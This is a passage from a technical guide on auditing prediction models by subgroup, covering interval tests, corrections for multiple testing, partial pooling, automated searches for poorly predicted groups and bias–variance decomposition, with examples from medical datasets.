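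Sutariya and Petersen point out that comparisons between groups lack the advantage of pairing, since the groups contain different people. But pairing can still help show whether a change of method benefits one group more than another. The analyst calculates each person's paired difference, averages these differences within each group and subtracts one average from the other.

To claim that a new method helps one group more than another, the analyst needs an interval for the difference between the two improvements, and that interval must exclude zero. Testing each group separately and comparing which results are significant is a mistake. Suppose the method lowers the error rate by 0.05 in both a large group and a small group, with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.04. Only the large group's improvement is significant, even though both improvements are the same size.

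Checking whether two groups' confidence intervals overlap can miss a difference that the data support. With 200 positive cases in each group, sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.70 have overlapping 95% intervals (0.74 to 0.86 and 0.64 to 0.76), but the interval for the difference, 0.02 to 0.18, excludes zero.

### An unresolved race gap in heart scans

A model may perform differently for two groups even when the measured gap isn't statistically significant. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports some gaps that looked large, but there was too little data to establish them. The study used TMED-2, a collection of heart ultrasound scans from a Boston hospital, to test two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. Of the 599 scans with a diagnosis, 505 came from white patients, 43 from Asian patients,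 27 from Black patients and 17 from Latino patients.

One model, SAMIL, sorts scans into three grades of disease. The researchers measured the share of scans it classified correctly in each grade, then averaged the three shares to get its balanced accuracy. They averaged this figure over three test sets of 120 scans.

| Patients | Scans in each test set | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
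| White | 100–106 | 74% | 63–84% |
| Black | 4–5 | 63% | 0–100% |
| Asian | 6–7 | 60% | 33–100% |
| Latino | 3–8 | 89% | 33–100% |

On average, SAMIL scored lower for Black and Asian patients than for white patients, but the study could not establish any gap by race. For Black patients, the score was 33% in one test set, 83% in another and 67% in the third, and the interval is too wide to rule out any score. The study also could not establish a gap by sex, although SAMIL scored 81% for women and 70% for men and this comparison used far more scans.

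The AUC intervals need more caution. The second model, PanEcho, ranked the Black patients' scans perfectly in all three test sets, yet its interval also ran from 0 to 1. When scans are perfectly ranked, any resample that includes both healthy and diseased patients has an AUC of 1. The lower values must come from resamples with only healthy or only diseased patients, where AUC is undefined. That makes the interval wider than it should be, but a perfect ranking of four or five scans is still weak evidence.

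Feeney and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to call either model valid for these groups. Herlihy and colleagues likewise found no significant variation between groups in the share of readmitted diabetes patients whom the model missed, but considered the result inconclusive because the intervals were so wide. To show that two groups' scores are practically equal, an analyst has to decide beforehand the largest gap that would not matter and then find that the whole interval for the gap lies within that limit.

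### Testing many groups

The more groups an analyst tests, the more likely at least one will show a significant gap by chance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no true gap. Testing at the 5% level means reporting gaps with p-values of 0.05 or less. If a model works equally well for everyone and the analyst runs 20 independent tests at this level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

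The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 20 tests each p-value must be at most 0.0025 to count as significant. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. It also reduces power, so the comparison of 0.80 with 0.70 would need about 550 positive cases per group instead of 290.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that the analyst reports. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of tests. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and reports that gap and every gap ranked above it. Suppose that six of 20 p-values are below 0.05:

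| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 0.0150 |

Without correction, the analyst would report six gaps. Bonferroni leaves one and Benjamini–Hochberg leaves four. Bonferroni suits a public claim that a model fails a particular group, where a single false alarm would do harm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening when somebody will check the findings on new data. Its guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every pattern of overlapping groups.

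Either correction must count every group whose results the analyst looked at, not only those that seemed worth testing. Fewer comparisons need less correction. Comparing every pair of twenty groups would take 190 tests, so Sutariya and Petersen's software tests each group only once, against people who differ from it on every attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with people who are not women and are 25 or older. A gap in that comparison could be due to sex, age or both.

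Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, shows how few subgroup differences may hold up to statistical checks. The study compared the AUCs of two models of death in intensive care, using the same 50,650 admissions and 158 groups chosen in advance. It resampled patients 2,000 times and corrected for overlap between groups. In nine groups, the difference between the models was distinguishable from a minimum of 0.05, but only one of these, patients admitted with heart problems, had enough patients for adequate power. Heart patients aged 80 or over ranked highest on the study's index, which combines the models' disagreement with the death rate, but were too few for a firm conclusion. Gaps found by an automated search are even more likely to be exaggerated, and Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven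 Discovery of Differential Performance*, warn that in small groups they may not recur in other samples.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling corrects for the exaggeration of extreme scores in small groups by moving each group's score towards the overall score, with the largest moves for the least certain groups:

pooled estimate = w × group score + (1 − w) × overall score, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

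Here τ is the between-group spread, the standard deviation of the groups' true scores, and SE is the standard error of the group's observed score. The weight w is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores rather than from sampling error.

Suppose a group of about 58 people has an error rate of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.06. The overall error rate is 0.20, and the standard deviation between groups is 0.03. The weight on the group's own rate is then w = 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0036) = 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.22. The method therefore treats 0.08 of the 0.10 gap between the group's rate and the overall rate as noise.

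Analysts estimate τ from the data by measuring how much the observed scores vary between groups and subtracting the variation that sampling error alone would produce. If nothing is left, the estimate of τ is zero and every group gets the overall score.

Herlihy and colleagues predict a group's score with a regression on its sex, age band and race, and on facts such as its members' average number of diagnoses. This uses what the analyst knows about each group, which pooling everyone towards one average ignores. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data from all women, all Hispanic patients and everyone over 80. The regression also has a separate term for each intersection, so it can represent a problem that affects only one intersection. A penalty on the size of the terms keeps them near zero unless the data support larger values. The researchers set the penalty's strength by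 cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression to part of the data and checking it on the rest.

To test this, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, so that they knew each group's true score, and repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000. Their regression was much more accurate than the raw scores, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, but two simple forms of partial pooling did about as well. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true score about as often as they should. This gain is useful, equivalent at best to having about 56% more people, but the interval for a group of six would still be wide.

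Later work has improved the estimates mainly by adding information. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) lets organisations that use the same model share summary results. The researchers trained an income model on Californian census data and estimated its error by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. Using results from the other places typically halved the error of these estimates and made them less accurate in only two places.

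Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of question from about 27 questions each. Pooling towards a single average barely helped, but the estimates improved much more when they also used records of how difficult the questions had been for earlier models. In a second dataset, of users' ratings of chatbot conversations, their intervals were about half as wide as the standard ones where data were scarcest. These groups consist of questions and conversations, so the gains may differ in size for groups of people.

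Partial pooling can hide a group that a model predicts badly. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased towards finding less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. In the example above, the 95% interval around the pooled estimate runs from about 0.17 to 0.27. If the group's true error rate is 0.30, it lies outside that interval but inside the group's own interval, 0.18 to 0.42. This is most likely when one small group differs from the rest, because the other groups' similar scores make τ small. Analysts should report the raw score, its interval and the number of people beside the pooled estimate. If the raw score looks bad, they can collect more cases from that group. With about 930 people and the same error rate of 0.30, the standard error would be 0.015, w would be 0.8 and the pooled estimate would be 0.28.

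## Searching for poorly predicted groups that nobody named

Comparing predefined groups can reveal a problem only if the groups are defined by the right attributes. The chest X-ray classifier that Bissoto and colleagues tested detects enlarged hearts, but any heart looks bigger on an X-ray taken from front to back than on one taken from back to front. Tubes and other devices in the image also affect such classifiers and often explain gaps that appear to be between men and women. Hospitals rarely record all these details. Even in this unusually well documented dataset, only 200 of the 22,281 test images had labels for pacemakers, which were common in one of the worst-predicted groups. Machine-learning researchers call the existence of such unrecorded groups hidden stratification.

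Recorded attributes combine into more groups than anyone could list by hand. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) examined a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. They described patients by 91 attributes, mostly illnesses, which define 34,716 groups even if each group uses at most two attributes. One of the groups the model predicted worst was patients with both anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, a combination few analysts would think to check. An automated search can find such groups, but the way it forms groups determines which failures it can detect.

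### Trying combinations of attributes

The most direct search scores combinations of attributes one at a time. It takes held-out cases with their attributes and losses and produces a ranked list of rules, such as "women over 60 in rural areas". Machine-learning papers call a group defined by such a rule a "slice". The number of rules grows very quickly with the number of conditions, so *AutoSlicer* (2022) has the user set a maximum number of conditions and a minimum group size. These limits also keep the rules readable and exclude groups too small to affect the model's overall performance.

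Pruning means skipping groups that cannot beat the worst one found so far. If a group contains e errors and the minimum size is N, no group inside it can have an error rate above e / N. A simple search for the group with the highest error rate works like this:

1. Score every group defined by one condition, and discard those with fewer than N people.
2. Drop every group for which e / N is no higher than the highest error rate so far.
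3. Add one condition to the remaining groups. Score a new group only if every broader group that contains it is still in the search and it has at least N people.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the maximum number of conditions, then report the group with the highest error rate.

Suppose a model makes errors on 50 of 400 held-out people (12.5%), and the analyst searches for subgroups of at least 50 people, each defined by at most three conditions.

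| Sex | Age | Area | People | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Under 60 | Urban | 80 | 8 |
| Women | Under 60 | Rural | 40 | 4 |
| Women | 60 or over | Urban | 50 | 5 |
| Women | 60 or over | Rural | 30 | 12 |
| Men | Under 60 | Urban | 80 | 8 |
| Men | Under 60 | Rural | 40 | 4 |
| Men | 60 or over | Urban | 50 | 5 |
| Men | 60 or over | Rural | 30 | 4 |

Among the groups with one condition, rural people have the highest error rate, 17.1%. Each of these groups has at least 21 errors, so e / N is at least 42% and the search can't drop any of them. Among the 12 groups with two conditions, rural people aged 60 or over have the highest error rate, with 16 errors in 60 people (26.7%). Eight of the 12 have 13 errors or fewer, so no large enough group inside them can have an error rate above 26%, and the search drops them. The only group with three conditions left to consider, rural women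 aged 60 or over, has too few people, so the search reports rural people aged 60 or over.

The model is wrong about 40% of the older rural women but only 13% of the older rural men, so it predicts half of the reported group about as well as everyone else. A lower minimum group size would have let the search find the women, but there are only 30 of them, and the Wilson interval for their error rate runs from 25% to 58%.

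Several published tools are variations on this search. SliceFinder scores combinations of attribute values directly, and Sagadeeva and Boehm's SliceLine (2021) uses linear algebra to make the search faster. DivExplorer, which *Divisi* (2025) classes as a frequent-itemset method, first lists all the combinations that are common enough and then scores them. Exceptional model mining, a more general approach, looks for groups in which a model behaves most differently than it does in the whole dataset.

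Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, adapted exceptional model mining to search for groups with a low AUC. Searching on AUC alone would favour tiny groups, because two people form a group with an AUC of zero if the model ranks the one with the event below the one without it. *SubROC* therefore multiplies each group's AUC gap by the group's size and by a factor that is smaller when the event is very rare or very common in the group. It also penalises a group's defining rule if the rule scores little better than a broader version of itself. Pruning cut the time for one search of census data from 20 hours to about 12 minutes.

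To test whether the method could find a group known to be badly predicted, Siegl and colleagues reversed a model's predictions for 54 people who fitted a randomly chosen rule. The weighted AUC search ranked this group at the top, but the unweighted one missed it. Searches using two other metrics, including AUPRC, missed it even when weighted. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no badly predicted group.

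### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

The group with the highest observed error rate tends to be one whose sampling error is large and positive. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of 50 separate groups of 100 people. The highest observed error rate among the groups will be about 17% on average.

Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) describes it in medical trials, where analysts look for patients whom a treatment harms. If they calculate a confidence interval as though they had named the group in advance, it contains the true effect less often than it should. The same reasoning applies to prediction errors.

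The problem is worst in small groups, because their scores vary most. When Siegl and colleagues searched five datasets for low AUCs without weighting, the worst groups averaged 22 to 29 people, just above the minimum of 20. Their average AUC was 0.64 to 0.95 below the overall AUC, so in some datasets the model seemed to rank nearly every pair in the wrong order. Only one of the 25 groups had a significantly low AUC in separate data.

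The remedy is to find groups in one half of the held-out data and score them in the other:

1. Divide the held-out people at random into two halves, keeping members of a household, or several records of one patient, in the same half.
2. Search the first half as freely as you like, and write down the rule for each group worth testing.
3. Apply those rules unchanged to the second half, and calculate each group's score, gap and confidence interval there.

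The second half of the data played no part in choosing the group, so its sampling error is as likely to make the group look better as worse. In the example above, rural people aged 60 or over had an error rate 17 percentage points higher than everyone else, with an apparent 95% interval of 5 to 28. Suppose a second half of 400 people contains 62 from this group, and the model is wrong about 11 of them and about 39 of the other 338. The gap is now 6 points, with an interval from −4 to 16. The model may well be worse for this group, but the second half does not confirm it because the interval includes zero.

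Splitting the data halves the number of people in each analysis, which makes standard errors about 41% larger. However, the analyst needs to correct for multiple testing only across the few groups that reach the second half, not across every rule in the search. The second half can be used for only one round of testing, so if the analyst adjusts the age limit after seeing a disappointing result, the new rule must be tested on new data.

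Larger groups replicate much better. With their weights applied, Siegl and colleagues took up to 100 candidate groups from each dataset and tested them on separate data, correcting for the number of tests. In the largest dataset, with almost 200,000 people, 99 of 100 passed. In three datasets of 30,000 to 49,000 people, 77, 38 and 22 of 100 passed, and in a dataset of 690 people, none of 41 passed. The groups that passed had less extreme AUC gaps, averaging 0.05 to 0.16 among the top five in each dataset. In one dataset, those top groups covered about half of the search data on average.

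### Trees fitted to the model's errors

A tree starts with everyone and repeatedly splits them into groups, each time by the attribute along which the model's performance varies most. Neher and Wolfson developed such a tree for clinical risk models. It takes the predicted risks, the outcomes and a set of attributes, which need not be the features the model uses. It produces non-overlapping groups, each with a short description and an estimated error.

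To check calibration by age, for example, the method sorts patients from youngest to oldest. At each age, it calculates what share of all actual deaths and what share of all predicted deaths come from patients younger than that. If patients under 60 account for 20% of the actual deaths but 30% of the predicted ones, the two shares differ by ten percentage points at age 60. The test statistic is the largest such difference at any age.

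The method then shuffles the pairs of predictions and outcomes among the patients 500 times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. It does this for every attribute, selects the one with the smallest p-value and divides the patients at the value with the largest difference. It repeats the process within each resulting group and stops when no attribute passes a corrected significance test or the tree is five levels deep. Replacing deaths and predicted deaths with other weights adapts the test to sensitivity or precision.

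Because the test compares shares, it can't detect a model that understates everyone's risk by the same proportion, so analysts should also check overall calibration. A tree can also miss a failure that appears only when two attributes combine. If a model overstates risk for young women and old men and understates it for old women and young men, the errors may cancel within each sex and each age group. Neither sex nor age alone would then give the tree a useful first split, but a rule search over pairs of attributes would find all four groups.

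In Neher and Wolfson's simulations, the tree detected miscalibration much more often than it identified the combination of attributes behind it. With 1,000 people and a well-calibrated model, the tree made a false split in 4.8% of datasets. They then added errors linked to two attributes, so that a person with both could, for example, have a predicted risk of 50% and a true risk of 38%. The tree split in 94% of those datasets but identified the combination in only 29%.

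They also applied the tree to GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments that ran in 15 countries from 1990 to 1993. They used data from 30,510 patients who had received one of two clot-dissolving drugs. They fitted six models of the risk of death within 30 days to 20% of the patients, searched for groups in another 60% and kept the remaining 20% as a test set. Two models used only age and Killip class, a grade of heart failure. The other four, including a random forest, used 17 features. To keep differences in treatment from looking like prediction errors, the researchers estimated what would have happened to each patient on streptokinase, one of the two drugs.

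The models had similar AUCs, from 0.78 to 0.82, and generally good overall calibration. But one of the fuller models predicted too few deaths among 5,013 patients (about 27% of those searched) who were outside the United States, had chest pain for more than an hour before relief and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. It predicted too many among 5,993 American patients (about 33%) with less severe heart failure and certain locations of heart damage. The most extreme errors were more common in the two simple models. Age, sex, blood pressure and Killip class helped define groups for several models on all three metrics (calibration, sensitivity and precision), but the groups changed with the metric.

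Neher and Wolfson then sorted the test patients into the same groups and recalculated the gaps. The two sets of gaps were highly correlated, and a minimum group size of 50 gave a good balance between stable results and keeping enough groups. The high correlations are encouraging, but they don't show how much the gaps shrank. If every gap were half as large in the test set, the correlation would still be perfect. For this reason, Neher and Wolfson describe the gaps from the search data as exploratory.

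### Clustering cases that look alike

Images have no ready-made attributes to combine, so researchers usually convert each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images, and let an algorithm group the embeddings. *Domino* (2022), a widely used method, can group cases by their true labels as well as their content. It may therefore group cases by outcome, which can produce gaps in performance between groups even when predictions are as good as possible.

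Bissoto and colleagues avoid that risk by leaving out the true labels. They take embeddings from CLIP, a general model trained on images and text, rather than from the classifier they are testing. They combine each embedding with the classifier's own prediction and fit 15 clusters to the validation images. Then they assign the test images to these clusters and calculate the classifier's performance in each. The clusters have no names, so the researchers describe each one by checking which recorded attributes are unusually common in it.

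*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by adding two artificial marks to X-rays so that both were linked to the disease label. Without any information about the marks, the method found clusters that reflected the classifier's accuracy for each combination of them. In real photographs of skin lesions, it found a cluster of 738 images on which a cancer classifier was only 5% accurate. Since 721 of these lesions were benign, the classifier must have labelled nearly all of them malignant. The clusters matched lesion colour and area well, but not patients' sex.

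The worst cluster in Bissoto and colleagues' later study of chest X-rays had an accuracy of 0.61. The classifier labeled almost every image in it as showing an enlarged heart, so it caught 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the normal ones. Its accuracy there is therefore close to the share of these images that really showed an enlarged heart. The clustering uses the predictions, and here it mostly grouped images with the same prediction rather than one kind of patient. Accuracy differed significantly from that of the remaining images in 11 of the 15 clusters, but AUC differed significantly only in this one.

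Other clusters were more informative. One contained many men with a high body-mass index, and the classifier caught only about 10% of their enlarged hearts. Another contained many images with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the classifier to do better on that cluster, its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, although they could measure this on only 200 labelled images.

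Seven of the 15 clusters had at least partly unknown characteristics. Two clusters with similar descriptions differed by 24 percentage points in sensitivity, so the recorded attributes did not explain the difference. The descriptions also depended on the embedding. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the gaps were about as large, but four clusters were associated with lung disease, compared with none before. An analyst could therefore find a real performance gap and still describe the affected patients wrongly.

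In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people make that mistake. They trained a model to recognise objects in photographs and used two clustering methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups with many errors. Fifteen computer science students looked at 20 photographs from each group and described where they thought the model failed. The researchers then collected new photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

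The researchers could check 136 of the descriptions, and 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% when students saw a random set of errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random set was statistically significant. The three students who saw each group all agreed on a description for only a quarter of the groups. Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs were no more likely to be correct than those that fitted fewer. Johnson and colleagues suggest that these methods select the errors within a broader category, such as trains in snow, and leave out similar images that the model gets right. The category can then look coherent and badly predicted even though the model predicts most of it correctly. The study used everyday photographs, so the percentages may not apply to groups of patients.

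### Finding the worst subset first

Another approach is to find the worst-predicted people first, fixing only their share of the population, and then describe them. In AFISP, Subbaswamy and colleagues' version, the user chooses the attributes that may define groups, and the method estimates the average loss for people with each combination of them. It then selects the people with the highest expected loss, for example the top 10%, and a rule-learning algorithm looks for short rules that distinguish them from the rest.

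They applied it to 60,998 hospital stays at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. The deterioration model had an AUC of 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst 5%. They chose the worst 10%, where the AUC fell below the 0.944 of a simpler comparison model, and extracted 13 groups. The model's AUC in these groups ranged from 0.81 for the 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease to 0.93 for the 3,035 patients transferred from a nursing facility. Nine of the 13 groups were defined by at least two attributes.

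AFISP is faster than an exhaustive search but less thorough. SliceFinder found 748 poorly performing groups in the same data, including all 13 that AFISP found, but many contained largely the same patients. In 50 simulated datasets with one faulty group, SliceFinder found the group about 95% of the time and AFISP about 83%, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. SliceFinder's running time rose much faster than AFISP's as the number of attributes increased.

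The gaps in the hospital study are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Subbaswamy and colleagues found and scored the groups in the same data. They also report p-values below 0.0001 for all 13 groups, but one group's 95% interval, 0.90 to 0.95, includes the threshold of 0.944, which is hard to reconcile with such a small p-value. The largest gaps are too big for these problems to matter much, but the smallest ones need confirmation.

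A group can also have a high expected loss without any flaw in the model. In the earlier example of groups A and B, every predicted risk was correct, but this search would still select B because its members' risks were close to 50%. Patients with sepsis or respiratory failure, who appear in several of the 13 groups, may be harder to rank because they are all very ill. To test whether more data would help, the researchers retrained the model with more patients who had anaemia and lung disease. With 2,000 such patients, the model's AUC in that group rose to about the level of many of the other groups, so at least part of the gap was due to a shortage of training data.

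### Checking calibration across overlapping groups

A search based on calibration looks for groups in which the predicted risks are too high or too low on average. Correct risks have no such errors apart from chance, so the search avoids selecting people merely because their outcomes are uncertain. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires good calibration in every group of a very large collection, such as all the groups that a small decision tree could define. A person can belong to many of these groups.

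*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) defines the error in a way that, for ordinary groups, amounts to

multicalibration error = the largest value, over all groups g, of Σ s(g, v) × |v − r(g, v)|

where the sum runs over the predicted risks v, s(g, v) is the share of all people who are in group g and have predicted risk v, and r(g, v) is the share of those people who have the event. Adjusting each group separately does not work when groups overlap. If women need higher predictions and rural patients need lower ones, correcting one group can undo the correction for the other among rural women.

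The factor s(g, v) makes small groups easy to overlook. If predictions are 20 percentage points too high for a group with 1% of the people, the group's error is 0.002, which is less than the 0.005 for a group with half the people and predictions one point too high. For this reason, *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports the worst error after dividing each group's error by the group's size. This measure doesn't give small groups less weight, but it brings back the winner's curse.

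Because checking every group in such a collection one by one is impractical, an analyst trains a second model, called an auditor, to predict the first model's errors from people's features. If the auditor succeeds on new cases, the first model has missed usable information in the features, so those people were not simply hard to predict. The type of auditor affects how much the first model can be improved. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) repeatedly corrects a model using an auditor's findings. In its results, auditors that could only shift a whole group's predictions up or down reduced the prediction error much less than decision trees or linear models did.

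*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller set of groups so that each can have a confidence interval. The researchers train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome rather than the prediction model's errors. People whom many of the trees sort together form a group, called a pocket. A second, simpler grouping covers errors that follow one strong feature. The researchers form the pockets on one sample and test the prediction model's average error in each pocket on another.

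They applied this audit to a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The score predicted costs, and they converted it into a predicted number of chronic illnesses. They used 48,784 synthetic records, each imitating one year of a patient's care. Overall, the score predicted an average of 1.35 illnesses per patient, close to the actual 1.36. But in a pocket with a third of the records, mostly patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, it predicted 0.78 too few illnesses per patient. In the four healthier pockets, it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many. The audit found no significant error in any pocket for a model trained to predict illnesses directly, so these patients' illnesses were predictable on average. The same pockets can therefore be used to compare models, whereas a search for groups in which two models disagree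 only shows where to investigate further, as Adu Bonsu cautions.

Modenesi and colleagues also planted errors in 15 simulated settings to compare how well different searches found them. When the errors were small, their method did better than every alternative in 12 settings, including some where errors in opposite directions cancelled out overall. In the other three, a search trained on the model's own errors did better. In two of those three, the planted error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome, which a forest trained on the outcome is unlikely to split on. The false alarm rate stayed near 5% when cases were independent but rose to 9% when cases were grouped into 150 clusters, as patients are grouped by hospital.

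## Dividing a group's error into irreducible error, bias and variance

After finding a group that a model predicts poorly, an analyst needs to know where the extra error comes from, because different sources of error have different remedies. When the metric is squared error, a group's average error is exactly the sum of irreducible error, bias and variance. Irreducible error would remain even if a method made the best possible use of the features. Bias is the further error that would remain if the analyst trained the method on many different samples and averaged its predictions. Variance is the error that comes from predictions changing with the training sample.

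### The division for squared error

Take all the people who share the same value of every feature, written x. Let m(x) be their average outcome, which for a yes-or-no event is their true risk. A model receives only x, so it gives them all the same prediction, f(x). For one of these people, with outcome y,

y − f(x) = [y − m(x)] + [m(x) − f(x)]

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The second bracket is the same number for all these people, and the first averages zero because m(x) is their average outcome. The product therefore averages zero as well, which leaves

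expected squared error = Var(y | x) + [f(x) − m(x)]²

The proof applies to held-out people. If a person's own outcome had been in the training data, it would have influenced f(x), and the product might not average zero.

The irreducible error, Var(y | x), is the variance of the outcome among people with identical features. No method can lower it, because it does not depend on the prediction. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) calls the second term learning error.

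Learning error depends on which people happened to be in the training data. Let f̄(x) be the average prediction for x over many training samples of the same size. Splitting f(x) − m(x) at f̄(x) and squaring, as before, gives

expected learning error = [f̄(x) − m(x)]² + average of [f(x) − f̄(x)]²

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Suppose a person's true risk is 0.3, and three equally likely training samples give predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The irreducible error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The average prediction is 0.4, so the bias is (0.4 − 0.3)² = 0.01. The variance is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04) / 3, or about 0.027. The expected squared error is the sum of the three, about 0.247.

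Averaging each part over a group's members gives the group's irreducible error, bias and variance, so for any two groups

performance gap = difference in irreducible error + difference in bias + difference in variance

Some papers define bias and variance differently. *FairTree* (2026), which presents a method for checking models by subgroup, defines bias as the average of a group's prediction errors and variance as their spread. That variance includes irreducible error, so a large value does not mean that more training data would help.

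### Matching the remedy to the cause

Suppose a model has an average squared error of 0.12 in one group, A, and 0.20 in another, B. (These are new groups, unrelated to the earlier A and B.)

| Part | A | B | B with four times the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Bias | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0175 |
| Total | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.1475 |

Variance accounts for 0.06 of the 0.08 gap and irreducible error for the other 0.02. If variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases from the group, four times as many cases would lower B's error from 0.20 to about 0.15, and no number of extra cases would lower it below 0.13. If B's error of 0.20 had instead consisted of 0.18 irreducible error, 0.01 bias and 0.01 variance, four times as many cases would have lowered it only to 0.1925.

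| Largest part | Remedies | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible error | new features, more exact measurement, fewer missing entries | a model with more features needs more cases |
| Bias | a more flexible method, or a separate model for the group | higher variance |
| Variance | more cases from the group, averaging several models, a simpler method | a simpler method may have more bias |

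Random mistakes in the recorded outcomes add to irreducible error. Systematic mistakes are worse, because they change m(x). If doctors miss half the cases of a disease in one group, a model that predicts half the true risk there will appear to have no bias.

Cases from other groups can also reduce a group's variance. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the error in a group g as approximately

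σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the number from everyone. The constants σ, τ, p and q determine how much each kind of data helps, and δ is the error that remains with unlimited data. If the outcome depends on the features in the same way in every group, other people's cases are useful and τ is large. If each group has its own model, τ is zero. Giving a small group's cases extra weight during training helped in some of their experiments, but the make-up of the training data had a more consistent effect. Very large weights can also increase variance, because a few people then have a strong influence on the model.

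Training groups together also has a drawback. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) derives bias and variance formulas for two groups that share a model, in which each group's variance depends on the noise in both groups' outcomes.

### The division for right-or-wrong predictions

For error rates, the three parts do not add up so simply. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, extended an earlier result for individual cases to groups. For people with given features, the optimal prediction is their more likely outcome, and the main prediction is the majority vote of models trained on many different samples. They define the parts as follows:

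- The noise N is the probability that the outcome differs from the optimal prediction.
- The bias B is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 if it does not.
- The variance V is the share of training samples that lead to a prediction different from the main one.

Their theorem then says

expected error = c_n N + B + c_v V

Here c_v is 1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 otherwise, and c_n is 2k − 1, where k is the share of training samples that lead to the optimal prediction.

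Suppose a person has a true risk of 0.3, so the optimal prediction is "no" and N is 0.3. If 80% of training samples produce a model that predicts "no", B is 0 and V is 0.2, so the expected error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.38. If only 20% do, the main prediction is "yes", which is not optimal, so B is 1. V is still 0.2, and the expected error is −0.6 × 0.3 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.62. Variance lowers the error in this second case because the models that disagree with the majority make the optimal prediction. Taking a majority vote would remove the variance and raise this person's expected error to 0.70.

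To divide a whole group's error, the analyst averages each term over the group's members. Chen and colleagues prove similar results for false positive and false negative rates. Because c_n depends on the method, even the noise term can change when an analyst switches methods. The noise term doesn't change in this way with squared error, so squared error is easier to interpret, even for a yes-or-no event.

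Chen and colleagues also show that if two groups have different irreducible error, an optimal model cannot have equal expected error in both. An optimal model has no bias or variance, so its expected error in each group equals that group's irreducible error. In the example above, optimal predictions would have errors of 0.10 in A and 0.12 in B. To make these equal without new information, a developer would have to make A's predictions worse. Chen and colleagues argue that in fields such as medicine it is better to collect more data than to reduce accuracy to make errors equal.

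### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on three datasets. The first was Adult, which contains 32,561 American census records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women did. Chen and colleagues trained a random forest without giving it the person's sex. Its error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 15.4. It missed 39% of the high-earning men and 45% of the high-earning women, and wrongly classed 11% of the lower-earning men and 3% of the lower-earning women as high earners.

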